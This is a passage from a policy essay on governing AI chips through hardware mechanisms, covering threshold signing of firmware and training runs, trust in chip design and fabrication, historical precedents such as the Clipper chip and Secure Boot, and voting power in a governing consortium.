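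They also suggest keeping each signing key inside a guarded processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and will not produce conflicting approvals, though nobody has worked out the details. Alternatively, chips could reject any approval that is not in a public record, as Buterin proposes for his weekly signatures, so a secret extension could not be used. Chips would then need a reliable way to check the record, even in data centres with no outside connection.

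### Joint control of training runs

The same technique can apply to a single computation. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would begin a large training run only after every designated party had signed the workload. Within one country, the parties might be regulators and independent auditors, and an international body could also take part. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

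Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes joint control in a plan for a Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Together, the member states would control all production of the latest AI chips, so they could require manufacturers to build joint control into every chip.

Sastry and colleagues observe that the resulting veto both spreads power and concentrates it. If all five parties must approve a run, no smaller group can start a dangerous one, but any single party can block a useful one. Sastry and colleagues point to other policies that gave many interested groups a veto and ended up blocking the progress they were meant to bring about. Requiring only four of the five signatures would remove each party's individual veto, but it would also let four parties override a justified warning from the fifth.

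The parties also need to know what they are approving. A developer may not want to reveal its methods to officials, let alone to a foreign government, but a key-holder who knows nothing about a run can only guess at its risks. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a planned run stays below a certain size. Such proofs work for questions the parties agreed on in advance, but are less help to a reviewer who suspects a danger that nobody has defined.

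Ansari lists several open practical questions, including who would choose the signatories, how they would look after their keys, and how much their approval would delay the start of a run. Another question is what happens when a signatory does not answer. If silence counts as refusal, an overworked agency can block a run without meaning to. If it counts as consent, a developer can benefit when the strictest signatory is unavailable, and an attacker has a reason to knock that signatory offline.

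Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the locks on US nuclear weapons, as a precedent. They describe these locks as requiring several authorised people to unlock a weapon. The comparison is fair as far as the mechanism goes, since the US government trusted its most dangerous weapons to a lock that nobody can open alone.

The history of these locks is less encouraging for shared control. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, says they were meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and America's allies, and that the allies were the original reason for them. President Kennedy's June 1962 order for the locks, reproduced in Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, is titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO". According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 message on a cryptography mailing list, officials worried about the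 countries that hosted the weapons, and about Warsaw Pact forces overrunning a base before anyone could use or remove the weapons.

The locks therefore divided control among individuals inside one chain of command, so the United States kept control of weapons stationed abroad and a host country could not unlock those on its own soil. For a foreign buyer of AI chips, a similar arrangement would be closer to what critics fear than to what supporters of joint control propose. The case shows that a government will accept a lock that takes several people to open when the government commands all of them, but it is little evidence of whether a government would accept one that also needed a rival's consent.

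### Counting independent key-holders

A threshold protects people only to the extent that the key-holders decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that three of five must sign a restriction, and that each has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure to sign an abusive one. If the five decide independently, the chance that exactly three give in is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or all five do so gives 0.86%. If one authority directs all five, they give in together, and the chance is 10%, the same as with a single key-holder.

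Partial dependence also does a lot of damage.

| Who directs the key-holders | Chance that at least three of five sign an abusive rule |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 0.86% |
| One master directs two, and the other three decide independently | 2.8% |
| One master directs three, and the other two decide independently | 10% |
| One master directs all five | 10% |

Once a master directs three key-holders, the independence of the other two makes no difference, because the master already has enough signatures. Under a unanimity rule, the master and both independent key-holders would all have to give in, and the chance of that is 0.1%.

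Independence has the opposite effect where a single refusal can do harm. If a licence needs all five signatures and each key-holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 41% when they decide independently, but 10% when one master directs them all. Independence therefore helps most when several key-holders must act together to cause harm, and it makes matters worse when one is enough. This is another reason to avoid requiring unanimity for licences.

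Real key-holders would rarely be as independent as the 0.86% figure requires, even if no single party controlled them all. A terrorist attack could frighten five governments into approving the same bad rule in the same week. They might also all buy the same model of hardware security module, the tamper-resistant device Petrie recommends for storing keys. An attacker who found a flaw in that model might be able to steal every key. If none of the governments had engineers who could understand a firmware update, they would all depend on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

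A practical test of key-holders' independence is whether one could refuse to sign without another being able to punish it, replace it or order it to sign. Two ministries of the same government would normally fail this test, while two rival states would usually pass, although one might still depend on the other for chips.

### The Clipper chip

The United States tried to reassure the public about the Clipper chip by dividing its keys between two government agencies. The chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls and other communications but let the government decrypt them for a lawful wiretap. Under the procedure the Department of Justice described in February 1994, each chip had its own 80-bit key, which was split into two components. Knowing only one gave no help in decrypting a call. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, held one component, and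 the Treasury's Automated Systems Division held the other.

This was a two-of-two scheme, so either agency could in theory block an improper request. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the investigators who would ask for the keys. The Attorney General announced which agencies would hold the keys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sets Rules for Eavesdropping Technology* (1994), and issued the procedures for releasing them, according to NIST. A president who wanted to misuse the system would have had to instruct two departments instead of one. The stronger outside check was the legal authority investigators needed for the wiretap itself, which they would have needed even if the keys had not been divided.

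The split also ended the first time investigators decrypted a call, because they had to recombine the two components to do so. From then on the whole key existed in one place, and only rules and procedures prevented its reuse. With a modern threshold scheme, by contrast, the parties can sign or decrypt without ever reconstructing the key, as the ICMC conference abstract *Threshold Cryptography* (2026) notes.

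The government asked for comments on the proposed standard, and the Federal Register (1994) recorded replies from 22 federal organisations, 22 industry organisations and many individuals. NIST said that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, and put many of the objections down to misunderstanding or disbelief of the government's promise that it would be voluntary. The Secretary of Commerce approved the standard despite the opposition.

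Officials did look for more independent key-holders. NIST told the Senate that a government working group was considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments. Using them would have addressed the weakness in the division of keys, but probably not the wider opposition, since many people did not want the government to be able to listen in at all. A government that divided the keys to AI chips between its own commerce and finance ministries would give foreign buyers even less protection than Clipper offered Americans, who could at least challenge a wiretap in their own courts and vote against the officials responsible.

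## Whether others can trust chips they did not design or make

Dividing an AI chip's signing keys among several parties achieves little if the chip also accepts commands from someone outside that group. A manufacturer could hide an extra public key in the chip's boot code, then sign updates alone while five governments believed that three of them had to agree. This possibility supports the critics' premises that only manufacturers, or governments with power over them, can install a governance tool, and that whoever installs it keeps final control.

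How much a buyer should worry depends on what it can check for itself, and that differs between the chip's design, its fabrication and its later updates.

| Point of control | What an insider could do | What a distrustful party can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a hidden command or a deliberate flaw | The published circuit plans and code, and the reasons for each choice | A weakness that only its author knows how to use |
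| Fabrication | Make chips that differ from the published plans | The production line and samples of finished chips | A difference in a chip that nobody sampled |
| Updates | Offer firmware that contains a new backdoor | The published code, and whether compiling it produces the file awaiting signature | Whether a chip with altered hardware really runs that file |

Updates are the easiest to check, provided the code is public. A key-holder can compile the code on its own computers, compute the hash of the result and refuse to sign any file with a different hash. Attestation can later show which firmware a chip is running. But the chip's own hardware produces the attestation, so someone who altered the hardware could make the chip report the approved firmware while running something else. Trusting the updates therefore also requires trusting the chip's design and fabrication.

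### How much of the chip outsiders must trust

A complete AI chip is too complex for outsiders to review easily, and manufacturers generally keep its design secret. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small control processors on each of its AI chips. Some handle communication with the host computer and can access everything in the chip, including its memory. A distrustful government would want to examine the firmware on all of these processors.

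Petrie and Aarne would instead require outsiders to trust only the guarantee processor, the small second processor in the flexHEG design. It is simpler than the AI chip and can be slower, and its designers can publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. If all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, its checks do not depend on the AI chip's reports about itself. However, the more the guarantee processor has to check, the larger it must be. To recheck the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, it would need roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

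A company other than the AI chip's manufacturer could supply this part. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it into the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own version of this component in Nvidia's NVL72 systems. This is an exception to the premise that only manufacturers can install such tools, though Nvidia's help would still matter. For example, Nvidia might have to change its data protection functions, which stop other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly.

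Putting the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip makes it hard for the owner to disconnect, but it also gives the AI chip's manufacturer and foundry control over how the processor is made. If the processor were a separate component, a country that distrusts those companies could make and inspect it, but the owner could detach it more easily.

Even a trustworthy guarantee processor does not make the rest of the AI chip safe. The processor might block a hidden command sent over the network, but a timer hidden in the AI chip could shut the chip down after three years without any command. Several governments could therefore share real control over the rules while the manufacturer kept a secret off switch. Only checks on the AI chip itself could rule this out.

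### Reviewing an existing design

Aarne and Petrie describe three routes to a design that rival states could accept. The quickest and probably the cheapest is for an international body to review a security design already on the market and adapt it. Companies have started to build on such designs for related purposes. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using security keys already built into processors to sign records of how a model was trained.

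Commercial designs have weaknesses that are hard to fix through review. Their makers usually prepare for attackers less capable than a hostile state, and they rush to release products before competitors do. Buyers cannot easily judge security, so the market does little to correct these habits. Security functions may also be so closely tied to a manufacturer's other secret technology that competitors could not copy them separately.

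Publishing a design avoids some of these problems but does not remove every suspicion. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening American standards, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which generates the random numbers that encryption systems need for their secret keys. The standard's formulas were public, as were the two fixed points they used on a mathematical curve. But whoever chose the points could have picked them so that they knew a secret number connecting the two. With that number, they could predict the generator's future output from a small amount of its past output. Outsiders could check all the arithmetic and still not know whether anyone had the number.

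For this reason, Aarne and Petrie want designers to justify each choice as well as publish it. A reviewer of Dual_EC_DRBG could have asked where the two points came from and insisted that they be chosen by a public procedure that gave nobody a chance to plant a secret. Such questions make it harder to hide a weakness, but reviewers have to recognise which choices matter. A state that is suspicious enough may still reject any design it did not help create.

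### Designing a new one together

In a joint project, engineers from rival states would agree on each part of the design and on the attacks it must withstand. They would see which alternatives their colleagues rejected and why, so a choice with a hidden purpose would be harder to defend. They could also design the system from the start for use between hostile states.

The main drawback of a joint project is delay. New circuitry already takes years to reach most of the chips used in frontier AI development, and negotiations would add to that. Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Rival governments that started from scratch would almost certainly miss that date. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology.

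A joint design is also less reassuring for states that cannot contribute much to it. A government without its own chip engineers would still have to rely on other people's judgement, though it might take some comfort from knowing that rivals had checked each other's work. The participants would still have to find a foundry they all trusted to make the chip.

### Processors from rival blocs

States that cannot agree on one trusted processor can use two. For example, the United States and China could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and every AI chip would have to include both. All decisions would go through both processors, and the chip would lock down if their outputs differed. If the American processor contained a hidden command to approve a forbidden training run, the Chinese one would not approve it, and the chip would lock down instead of starting the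 run. Other countries could trust the arrangement as long as they believed the United States and China were not conspiring.

Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of the system's cost. They roughly guess that AI developers could bear an increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level support. On those figures, doubling the processors would need more political backing than an ordinary regulation has.

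Either bloc can stop the chip by making its own processor disagree, just as either of two key-holders can block an action that needs both signatures. A backdoor that could have been used to give orders can then only cause a shutdown, which is less useful for breaking the rules but enough for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that one faulty or compromised processor would be overruled. With two blocs, though, the third processor would have to come from a country that both trusted.

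Duplication does not help if the flaw is in the specification. If both blocs had built their processors around Dual_EC_DRBG, the outputs would have matched and both processors would have shared the suspected weakness. Another component also has to compare the outputs, and anyone who could tamper with it could bypass both processors. Aarne and Petrie's proposal therefore still requires an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps made of nested layers from different blocs.

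### Why enclosures are harder to check than logic

Engineers can specify exactly what a circuit or program should do and, in some cases, prove mathematically that the design does it (formal verification). An enclosure depends on materials, sensors and manufacturing quality, so no comparable proof can show that an attacker with new tools will never get through. Aarne and Petrie describe the design of physical defences as a much less established science than cryptography.

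Secrecy about how security devices work makes them harder to trust. FIPS 140 is an American standard for such devices, and in April 2025 only four on sale had its highest rating, according to Petrie and Aarne. IBM and Private Machines sold them, and neither had published much about how their defences work. Nobody had publicly broken these four, although someone had broken an older IBM device, and it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. A foreign government could hardly accept them without learning how they work, but that knowledge might also help it to break them. Engineers would also have to adapt the devices' enclosures to the heat that AI chips produce.

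Petrie and colleagues say that all parties could trust flexHEG only if it could resist tampering even by states, and concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is easier to make, because it needs no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery. Inspectors could add seals and constant video monitoring, as they do for nuclear materials. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but defeating them unnoticed on a large share of the chips in a data centre would be difficult. This protection may be enough for verification, which aims to discover cheating afterwards, but it is not enough for a rule that must never be broken, since an owner could open the enclosure and accept the consequences.

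Aarne and Petrie think that the enclosure is the part most likely to need a new joint design, while an existing design may be good enough for the guarantee processor. Their alternative is for each bloc to make the enclosures for its rival's chips. This would not work for guarantee processors, because a bloc that built its rival's processors could leave a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict the rival's computing.

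### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already provide some of what a guarantee processor needs. Both are designs for a root of trust, the security circuit that checks a chip's firmware and supports attestation. Aarne and Petrie cite them as examples of non-profit, open-source work that an international design could use. They add that such projects have limited resources, which governments and philanthropists could easily increase.

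Caliptra is intended for data centre chips, including AI chips. According to its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, it began in the Open Compute Project, and its source code is now in the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation. A consortium manages the circuit design and firmware, and outsiders can examine both. The security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, aiming among other things to test its defences against deliberately induced faults and to check that nobody could silently omit a measurement of the firmware.

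However, the consortium manages the design, not the chips that contain it. Each company that puts Caliptra into its product signs the firmware with its own key. The specification also requires the chip owner's signature, but when the chip starts from cold, it normally takes the owner's public key from the firmware file itself. Someone who replaced the file could therefore also supply a different owner key, although attestation would reveal the change. The chip's designer can choose to prevent this by including fuses that permanently record a hash of the owner's public key. Caliptra then will not start any firmware that lacks that owner's signature.

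When the fuses are in use, neither the vendor nor the chip's owner can change Caliptra's firmware alone. This is a small working example of shared control. A jointly owned body could in principle hold the second key instead of the chip's owner. But the arrangement covers only two parties, and the vendor still builds the chip that checks their signatures.

The vendor also vouches for the chip's identity. During manufacture it issues a certificate for a key derived from a secret in the chip, and a dishonest vendor could certify a device as something it is not. Owners can partly protect themselves against theft of the factory secret by adding their own random data after delivery, which gives the chip a new identity that a thief cannot work out from the old secret. This helps an owner recognise its own chips, but it does not prove that the vendor built them honestly.

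Caliptra's specification does not cover the foundry's work, physical protection, testing after manufacture, certification, or attacks in which someone opens the chip's package, all of which matter to states that distrust each other. It lists the threat that the surrounding chip could send Caliptra false measurements, but gives no countermeasure. Caliptra is therefore a useful component for a shared scheme, but even a sound root of trust cannot guarantee that the rest of the chip is trustworthy.

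OpenTitan distinguishes between the "silicon creator", which supplies the chip, and the "silicon owner". According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the owner has its own keys for signing code and decides how many to use. Under the project's rules for transferring ownership, in a copy published by Open Se Cura, either the creator or the current owner must approve a new owner's keys. An owner can therefore pass the chip on without the creator's approval. But the creator can also approve new owners, so a buyer has reason to ask what would prevent it from approving someone else against the buyer's will.

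### From the published design to the finished chip

A published design shows what a chip should contain, but a foundry could add a small circuit that does nothing until it receives one particular input. If that input were a 128-bit number, ordinary tests would almost certainly not trigger the circuit, and the published design would not show it even if the designer had been honest.

Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body, or the main member states, to oversee the production of guarantee processors. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, so making any other design would require an inspector's permission. Observers from each major bloc would watch the factory in person and through cameras. Processors would go in tamper-evident packaging to randomly chosen testing facilities not run by their maker. Members would also invite outside researchers and intelligence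 agencies to try to defeat these controls, and reward them if they succeeded.

Inspectors would then examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would feed the devices unexpected inputs, test the self-disabling mechanism and compare detailed images of the circuits with the design. If *n* devices contain a hidden change and inspectors sample a share *p* of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this chance is 63% if 1,000 devices are altered and inspectors sample one in 1,000. They also suggest saving money by taking the most detailed images of only some of the sampled devices. The right-hand column below shows the effect of taking these images of one sampled device in ten.

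| Altered devices | Chance of sampling at least one | Chance of imaging at least one in full detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching changes to many devices but very unlikely to catch changes to only a few. Someone who wanted to train a large model in secret would need thousands of altered chips and would run a high risk of discovery. But Aarne and Petrie point out that compromising a single device may be enough to steal a powerful model. The percentages also hold only if inspectors recognise every altered circuit they see. If they miss half the alterations, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips falls from 63% to 39%, even with full imaging of every sample.

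A manufacturer that wanted leverage over all its foreign customers would have to alter many chips, so the samples would almost certainly include some altered ones. It might instead try to alter only the chips meant for one country. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection from all the devices produced. This works only if customers buy the same product, because a version made for a single country cannot be mixed with everyone else's.

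Another protection is to keep the foundry from knowing what a chip will do. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the checks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user arranges after manufacture. Users can arrange the same logic in many ways, which makes it hard for a foundry to know where to place a harmful circuit. The regular structure of FPGAs may also make them easier to compare with the plans.

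Such checks could help answer questions like those China's regulator asked Nvidia about backdoors, but only for the components they cover. Oversight of guarantee processors would not show what is inside the AI chips next to them. To extend it to the AI chips, Nvidia would have to show rival governments its chip designs, and foundries would have to admit those governments' observers. This would be easier to organise because there are few advanced foundries, but for the same reason one refusal could leave a large share of AI chips unchecked.

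If these controls worked, a manufacturer could install a shared tool without keeping final control of it, contrary to what the critics assume. For now, a buyer has much less evidence to rely on. Nobody has tried the full programme because there is no complete flexHEG system to test. The existing prototypes test whether a device can monitor a chip, but not whether rival states would believe its reports.

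### Secure Boot on personal computers

Personal computers show how one company can keep a central role even when owners can install their own keys. UEFI Secure Boot, introduced with Windows 8, checks signatures on the software that runs before the operating system. Microsoft (2025) describes a platform key at the top, which usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer, and key exchange keys below it, whose holders can change the lists of allowed and blocked software. Any one of these holders can change either list alone, so the threshold is one for both permissions and restrictions.

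All Windows devices have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot began. Microsoft does not make most of these computers, but their manufacturers install its keys before sale. Microsoft also signs startup programs from other companies, and a rival operating system will normally start on these computers only if Microsoft has signed its startup program or the owner changes the settings.

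Owners can replace the keys on many machines. NSA (2018) explained how organisations that wanted more control could create their own platform key for each device, but NSA (2020) warned that they might then have to sign their own startup software and drivers. A government department can reasonably be expected to do this, but most households cannot. Data centre operators have the staff for it, so an owner's key in an AI chip would probably be used more than one in a home computer. Still, the right to add a key does little for owners who find it easier to keep the default.

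In 2026, Microsoft had to replace Secure Boot certificates dating from 2011. Two expired in June and the last on 19 October. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quotes a Microsoft director who called the replacement one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem. Most computers would get the new certificates through ordinary updates, but some first needed new firmware from their manufacturer. Computers running unsupported versions of Windows would not get them unless the owner had joined an extended support programme.

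The expiry caused little visible disruption because computers with old certificates still start, but they no longer receive new protections for the startup process, including updates to the list of blocked software. Microsoft had been replacing the certificates since 2024, but Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reported that a meaningful number of devices had not completed the change when the June deadline passed. The Japanese site @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reported that Microsoft was still distributing the new certificates in November and that the change had unexpectedly sent some computers into recovery mode, where the owner needs a special key to unlock the disk. The new certificates are also Microsoft's, so the replacement did not reduce owners' dependence on the company.

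Microsoft could safely miss its own deadline because computers kept working after a certificate expired, but a flexHEG chip would lock down if nobody updated its firmware in time. Data centres have professional staff and far fewer machines to update, so they should manage better than the owners of home computers. But their updates would also need signatures from several governments, and a delay by any one of them could leave operators too little time to install the updates.

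## Membership, votes and legal seat of a governing consortium

Before several governments can sign a firmware update, somebody has to write it, test it and send it to them in good time. If chips also need operating licences, somebody has to receive applications and deal with complaints about refusals. An organisation that does this work for all the key-holders may acquire much of the power that the signature threshold was supposed to divide. The critics' premise that control cannot be reliably divided therefore applies to institutions as well as to cryptography, because one member may dominate the body that decides what to sign even if every chip counts signatures correctly.

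Designers have worked out the chips in far more detail than the institutions that would govern them. Ansari notes that there are only concepts for requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone can disable a chip. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shut-off is political, because many states will refuse to accept a single point of leverage over their computing.

States can create a consortium by treaty, which usually gives it some immunity from the courts and police of its host country. The other legal form is a company, cooperative or association that the members set up under one country's ordinary law. This is quicker and lets companies join on equal terms, but the consortium then has to obey that country's orders like any local firm.

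### Four kinds of membership

Every choice of members leaves somebody out.

| Members with votes | Who has no vote | Whom the members could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Major states only | Smaller states, chip companies and chip users | Smaller states and their companies |
| Major states, plus smaller states sharing one vote | Chip companies and users | Smaller states that the rest of their bloc outvotes |
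| Manufacturers only | Governments, chip owners and new chip designers | Customers and would-be competitors |
| States, companies and independent bodies | Groups too small or poor to organise | Whoever is outside the winning alliance |

Smaller states have little to bargain with. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of public cloud services that found data centres offering GPUs, the type of processor used for most AI work, in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 such data centre regions, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A country that rents its computing abroad is affected by the rules on AI chips but has no chips or factories to withhold in a negotiation. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that AI will probably need a multilateral institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency,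 which inspects nuclear sites.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states, or groups of states, to hold the keys to flexHEG chips. They worry that smaller states would then have little reason to cooperate, and suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one key-holder. If every key-holder must sign a rule change, the bloc has a veto, but its members can use it only as a group. Suppose 30 small states decide by majority how to use their key. A major state that wants their signature needs to win over 16 of them, perhaps with aid or cheap chips, and can ignore the other 14. Requiring a larger majority would mean the major state had to win over more members, but would also make it harder for the bloc to agree on anything.

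A consortium of manufacturers could start soonest, because its members know the chips and would not need a treaty. But a new chip designer would need the consortium to recognise its products, and established companies would be tempted to delay recognition or attach expensive conditions. Chip owners would have no vote on the price of a licence. Several American companies might also amount to a single key-holder.

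Mixed membership sounds the fairest, and descriptions of flexHEG often assume it. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, summarises a presentation by the organisation Atlas Computing in which "a range of stakeholders" could agree on anything from safety rules to ways of sharing AI's benefits. That phrase could describe a body in which companies and independent institutes vote, or one in which governments consult them and then decide. The Chip Security Act follows the second pattern.

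If companies and institutes get votes, somebody has to decide how many. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies could have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for themselves. A state that can give orders to such a company would control two votes. Independent bodies raise a similar problem if one government funds them or appoints their directors. One remedy is to require separate majorities of the states, the companies and the independent bodies for any restriction. A government that controlled every company would still need majorities in the other two groups. But this gives each group a veto, including the companies that the rules are meant to restrain.

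### A coalition led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed plan for a body run by major states, a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans until the dangers are under control. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require permission for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors in data centres would do most of the checking at first, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips.

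An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its only initial members would be the United States and China. Both would have to approve every new decision, and either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. The Council could invite other countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

The American and Chinese governments would have considerable power over everyone else's research. No training run large enough to need permission could start in any member country until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. A French company planning such a run would have to submit all its training code and give supervised access to its data, unless its work was exempt. The technical body would then share what it received with Washington and Beijing. The draft includes access logs and protections against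 copying, but the company would still reveal its methods to two governments whose domestic AI companies compete with it.

The Council's members would also have protections that other countries lacked. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly offset this by having both countries run their own verification, using their intelligence services and all the coalition's data. Any country in the treaty may request an inspection or complain about another, but the Council decides whether there was a violation. It can then order the offender to give up AI hardware, or recommend sanctions and even military action. The draft does not require an accused Council member to stand aside, and it provides no appeal to a court. The Council can also amend the treaty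 by itself. Other parties may suggest amendments, and they attend a review conference every three years.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China's claim to the island complicates its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then have no vote on the rules, even though it would accept inspections of the factories on which the whole scheme depends.

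Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, since no agreement on AI can work without the United States and China. The Council could admit further members with significant power or leverage. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. That comparison may justify a coalition, but it is no reason for two governments to judge complaints against themselves.

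The flexHEG arrangement is broader than this coalition because groups of smaller states can hold a key and a chip applies a rule set the same way whoever owns it. To exempt its own data centres, a founding member would have to break the protection on its chips or obtain signatures for a looser rule set; refusing an inspection would not be enough. The coalition could begin sooner, since human inspectors can approve training runs on existing chips.

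### Why votes are not the same as power

Members of a consortium will usually want different numbers of votes. A chip can easily handle this by adding up the voting weights of the members that have signed instead of counting the signatures. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power.

Suppose that member A has 40 votes, members B and C have 30 each, and a decision needs 67. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the combinations of members that can pass a decision but would fail if that member left.

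1. A and B together have 70 votes, which is enough. If either leaves, the decision fails, so both are decisive.
2. A and C also have 70 votes, so both of them are decisive.
3. All three together have 100 votes. If B or C leaves, 70 remain and the decision still passes. If A leaves, only 60 remain and it fails. Only A is decisive.
4. B and C without A have 60 votes, which is not enough.

A is decisive three times, and B and C once each. The total is five, so A has 60% of the power and the others have 20% each. A also has a veto, because nothing can pass without it. A has ten more votes than B or C, but three times the power of either.

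The number of votes required matters as much as the weights.

| Votes required | Combinations that can pass a decision | Power of A | Power of B and of C | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Any two members, or all three | 33% | 33% each | Nobody |
| 67 | A with B, A with C, or all three | 60% | 20% each | A |
| 71 | All three only | 33% | 33% each | Everybody |

Winning 40 votes instead of 30 gains A nothing if its negotiator then accepts a threshold of 60 or 71 votes.

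Banzhaf's method treats every combination of members as equally likely, but in real politics some are more likely than others. If B and C always vote together, they act as one member with 60 votes. Neither they nor A can then pass anything alone, so each side has half the power. A's share falls from 60% to 50%, but it keeps its veto. The index also doesn't account for what a decision does. A can use its veto to protect itself when members vote on a restriction, but it can also use the veto as an off switch when they vote on a licence.

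Votes could be allocated in proportion to computing power, on the argument that those with the most at stake should have the most say. Gomes cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. With 75 votes and a threshold of 67, the United States could pass anything by itself, and the other two members could neither pass nor block a proposal.

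A limit of 40 votes for any one member would prevent this, but the other 35 votes would have to be reallocated. How that is done determines whether most countries have any influence. If China and the rest of the world divide the 35 votes in proportion to their present shares, China ends up with 36 votes and the rest with 24. The United States and China can then pass anything with their combined 76 votes, while neither can reach 67 with only the rest of the world's support, so the rest of the world is never decisive. If China and the rest of the world instead divide the 35 votes equally, China has 32.5 and the rest 27.5. The United States can then reach 67 with either of them, and the rest of the world has 20% of the power.

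Allocating votes by population would instead give China about four times as many as the United States. The mathematician Lionel Penrose suggested using the square root of population, which would give China about twice as many, so that citizens of large and small countries would have equal influence through their representatives. That is a reasonable aim for a world parliament, but the country with most of the chips would be unlikely to accept it.

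### Vetoes and slow decisions

Vetoes protect members from each other but can block a rule everyone needs. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing their agreement, so that it is as responsive and flexible as possible. A simple calculation suggests that a larger membership need not make it much less responsive. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a justified restriction and a 10% chance of supporting an abusive one.

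| Rule for adopting a restriction | Chance that a justified one passes | Chance that an abusive one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, both must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Five members, all must agree | 59% | 0.001% |
| Five members, any four must agree | 92% | 0.046% |
| Five members, two with a veto, and at least two of the other three must agree | 79% | 0.028% |

The first row represents a Council of the United States and China. The last row adds three members, which could be blocs of states, and keeps both countries' vetoes. With this change, justified restrictions pass almost as often, but abusive ones pass only about 1/36 as often. Giving every member a veto causes much more of the delay in a large body than letting more members vote.

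The percentages are only illustrations, and they don't account for how long a decision takes. Five governments need more time to read a proposal than two governments do, and a restriction that passes after six months may come too late.

For this reason the draft agreement lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, act alone in an emergency. If waiting would endanger security, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This is a sensible way to allow fast action without giving up the vetoes. However, each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and it is unclear from the draft whether a member could use this power to cancel an emergency change before the 30 days are over.

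States without a veto need some other protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a baseline rule set could provide it, because an outvoted state could let the new rules expire on its chips and fall back on the limited computing that is always allowed. They also see a case for letting a large majority overrule one state, because a veto would protect a country that was close to dominating AI. States might accept majority rule if they did not know which of them would be in the lead when it mattered.

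Vetoes are therefore easier to justify for permanent restrictions, where an abusive rule could last for years, than for temporary ones.

### Intelsat and the decline of a dominant member

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, Intelsat, began in 1964 as a joint venture to run a worldwide satellite network. Comsat, a private company created by an act of Congress, represented the United States, which had the technology. Comsat started with 61% of the votes and also managed the system. Under the interim agreement, important decisions needed a share of the votes at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's share. Comsat therefore needed allies to pass these decisions, but the other members could not outvote it.

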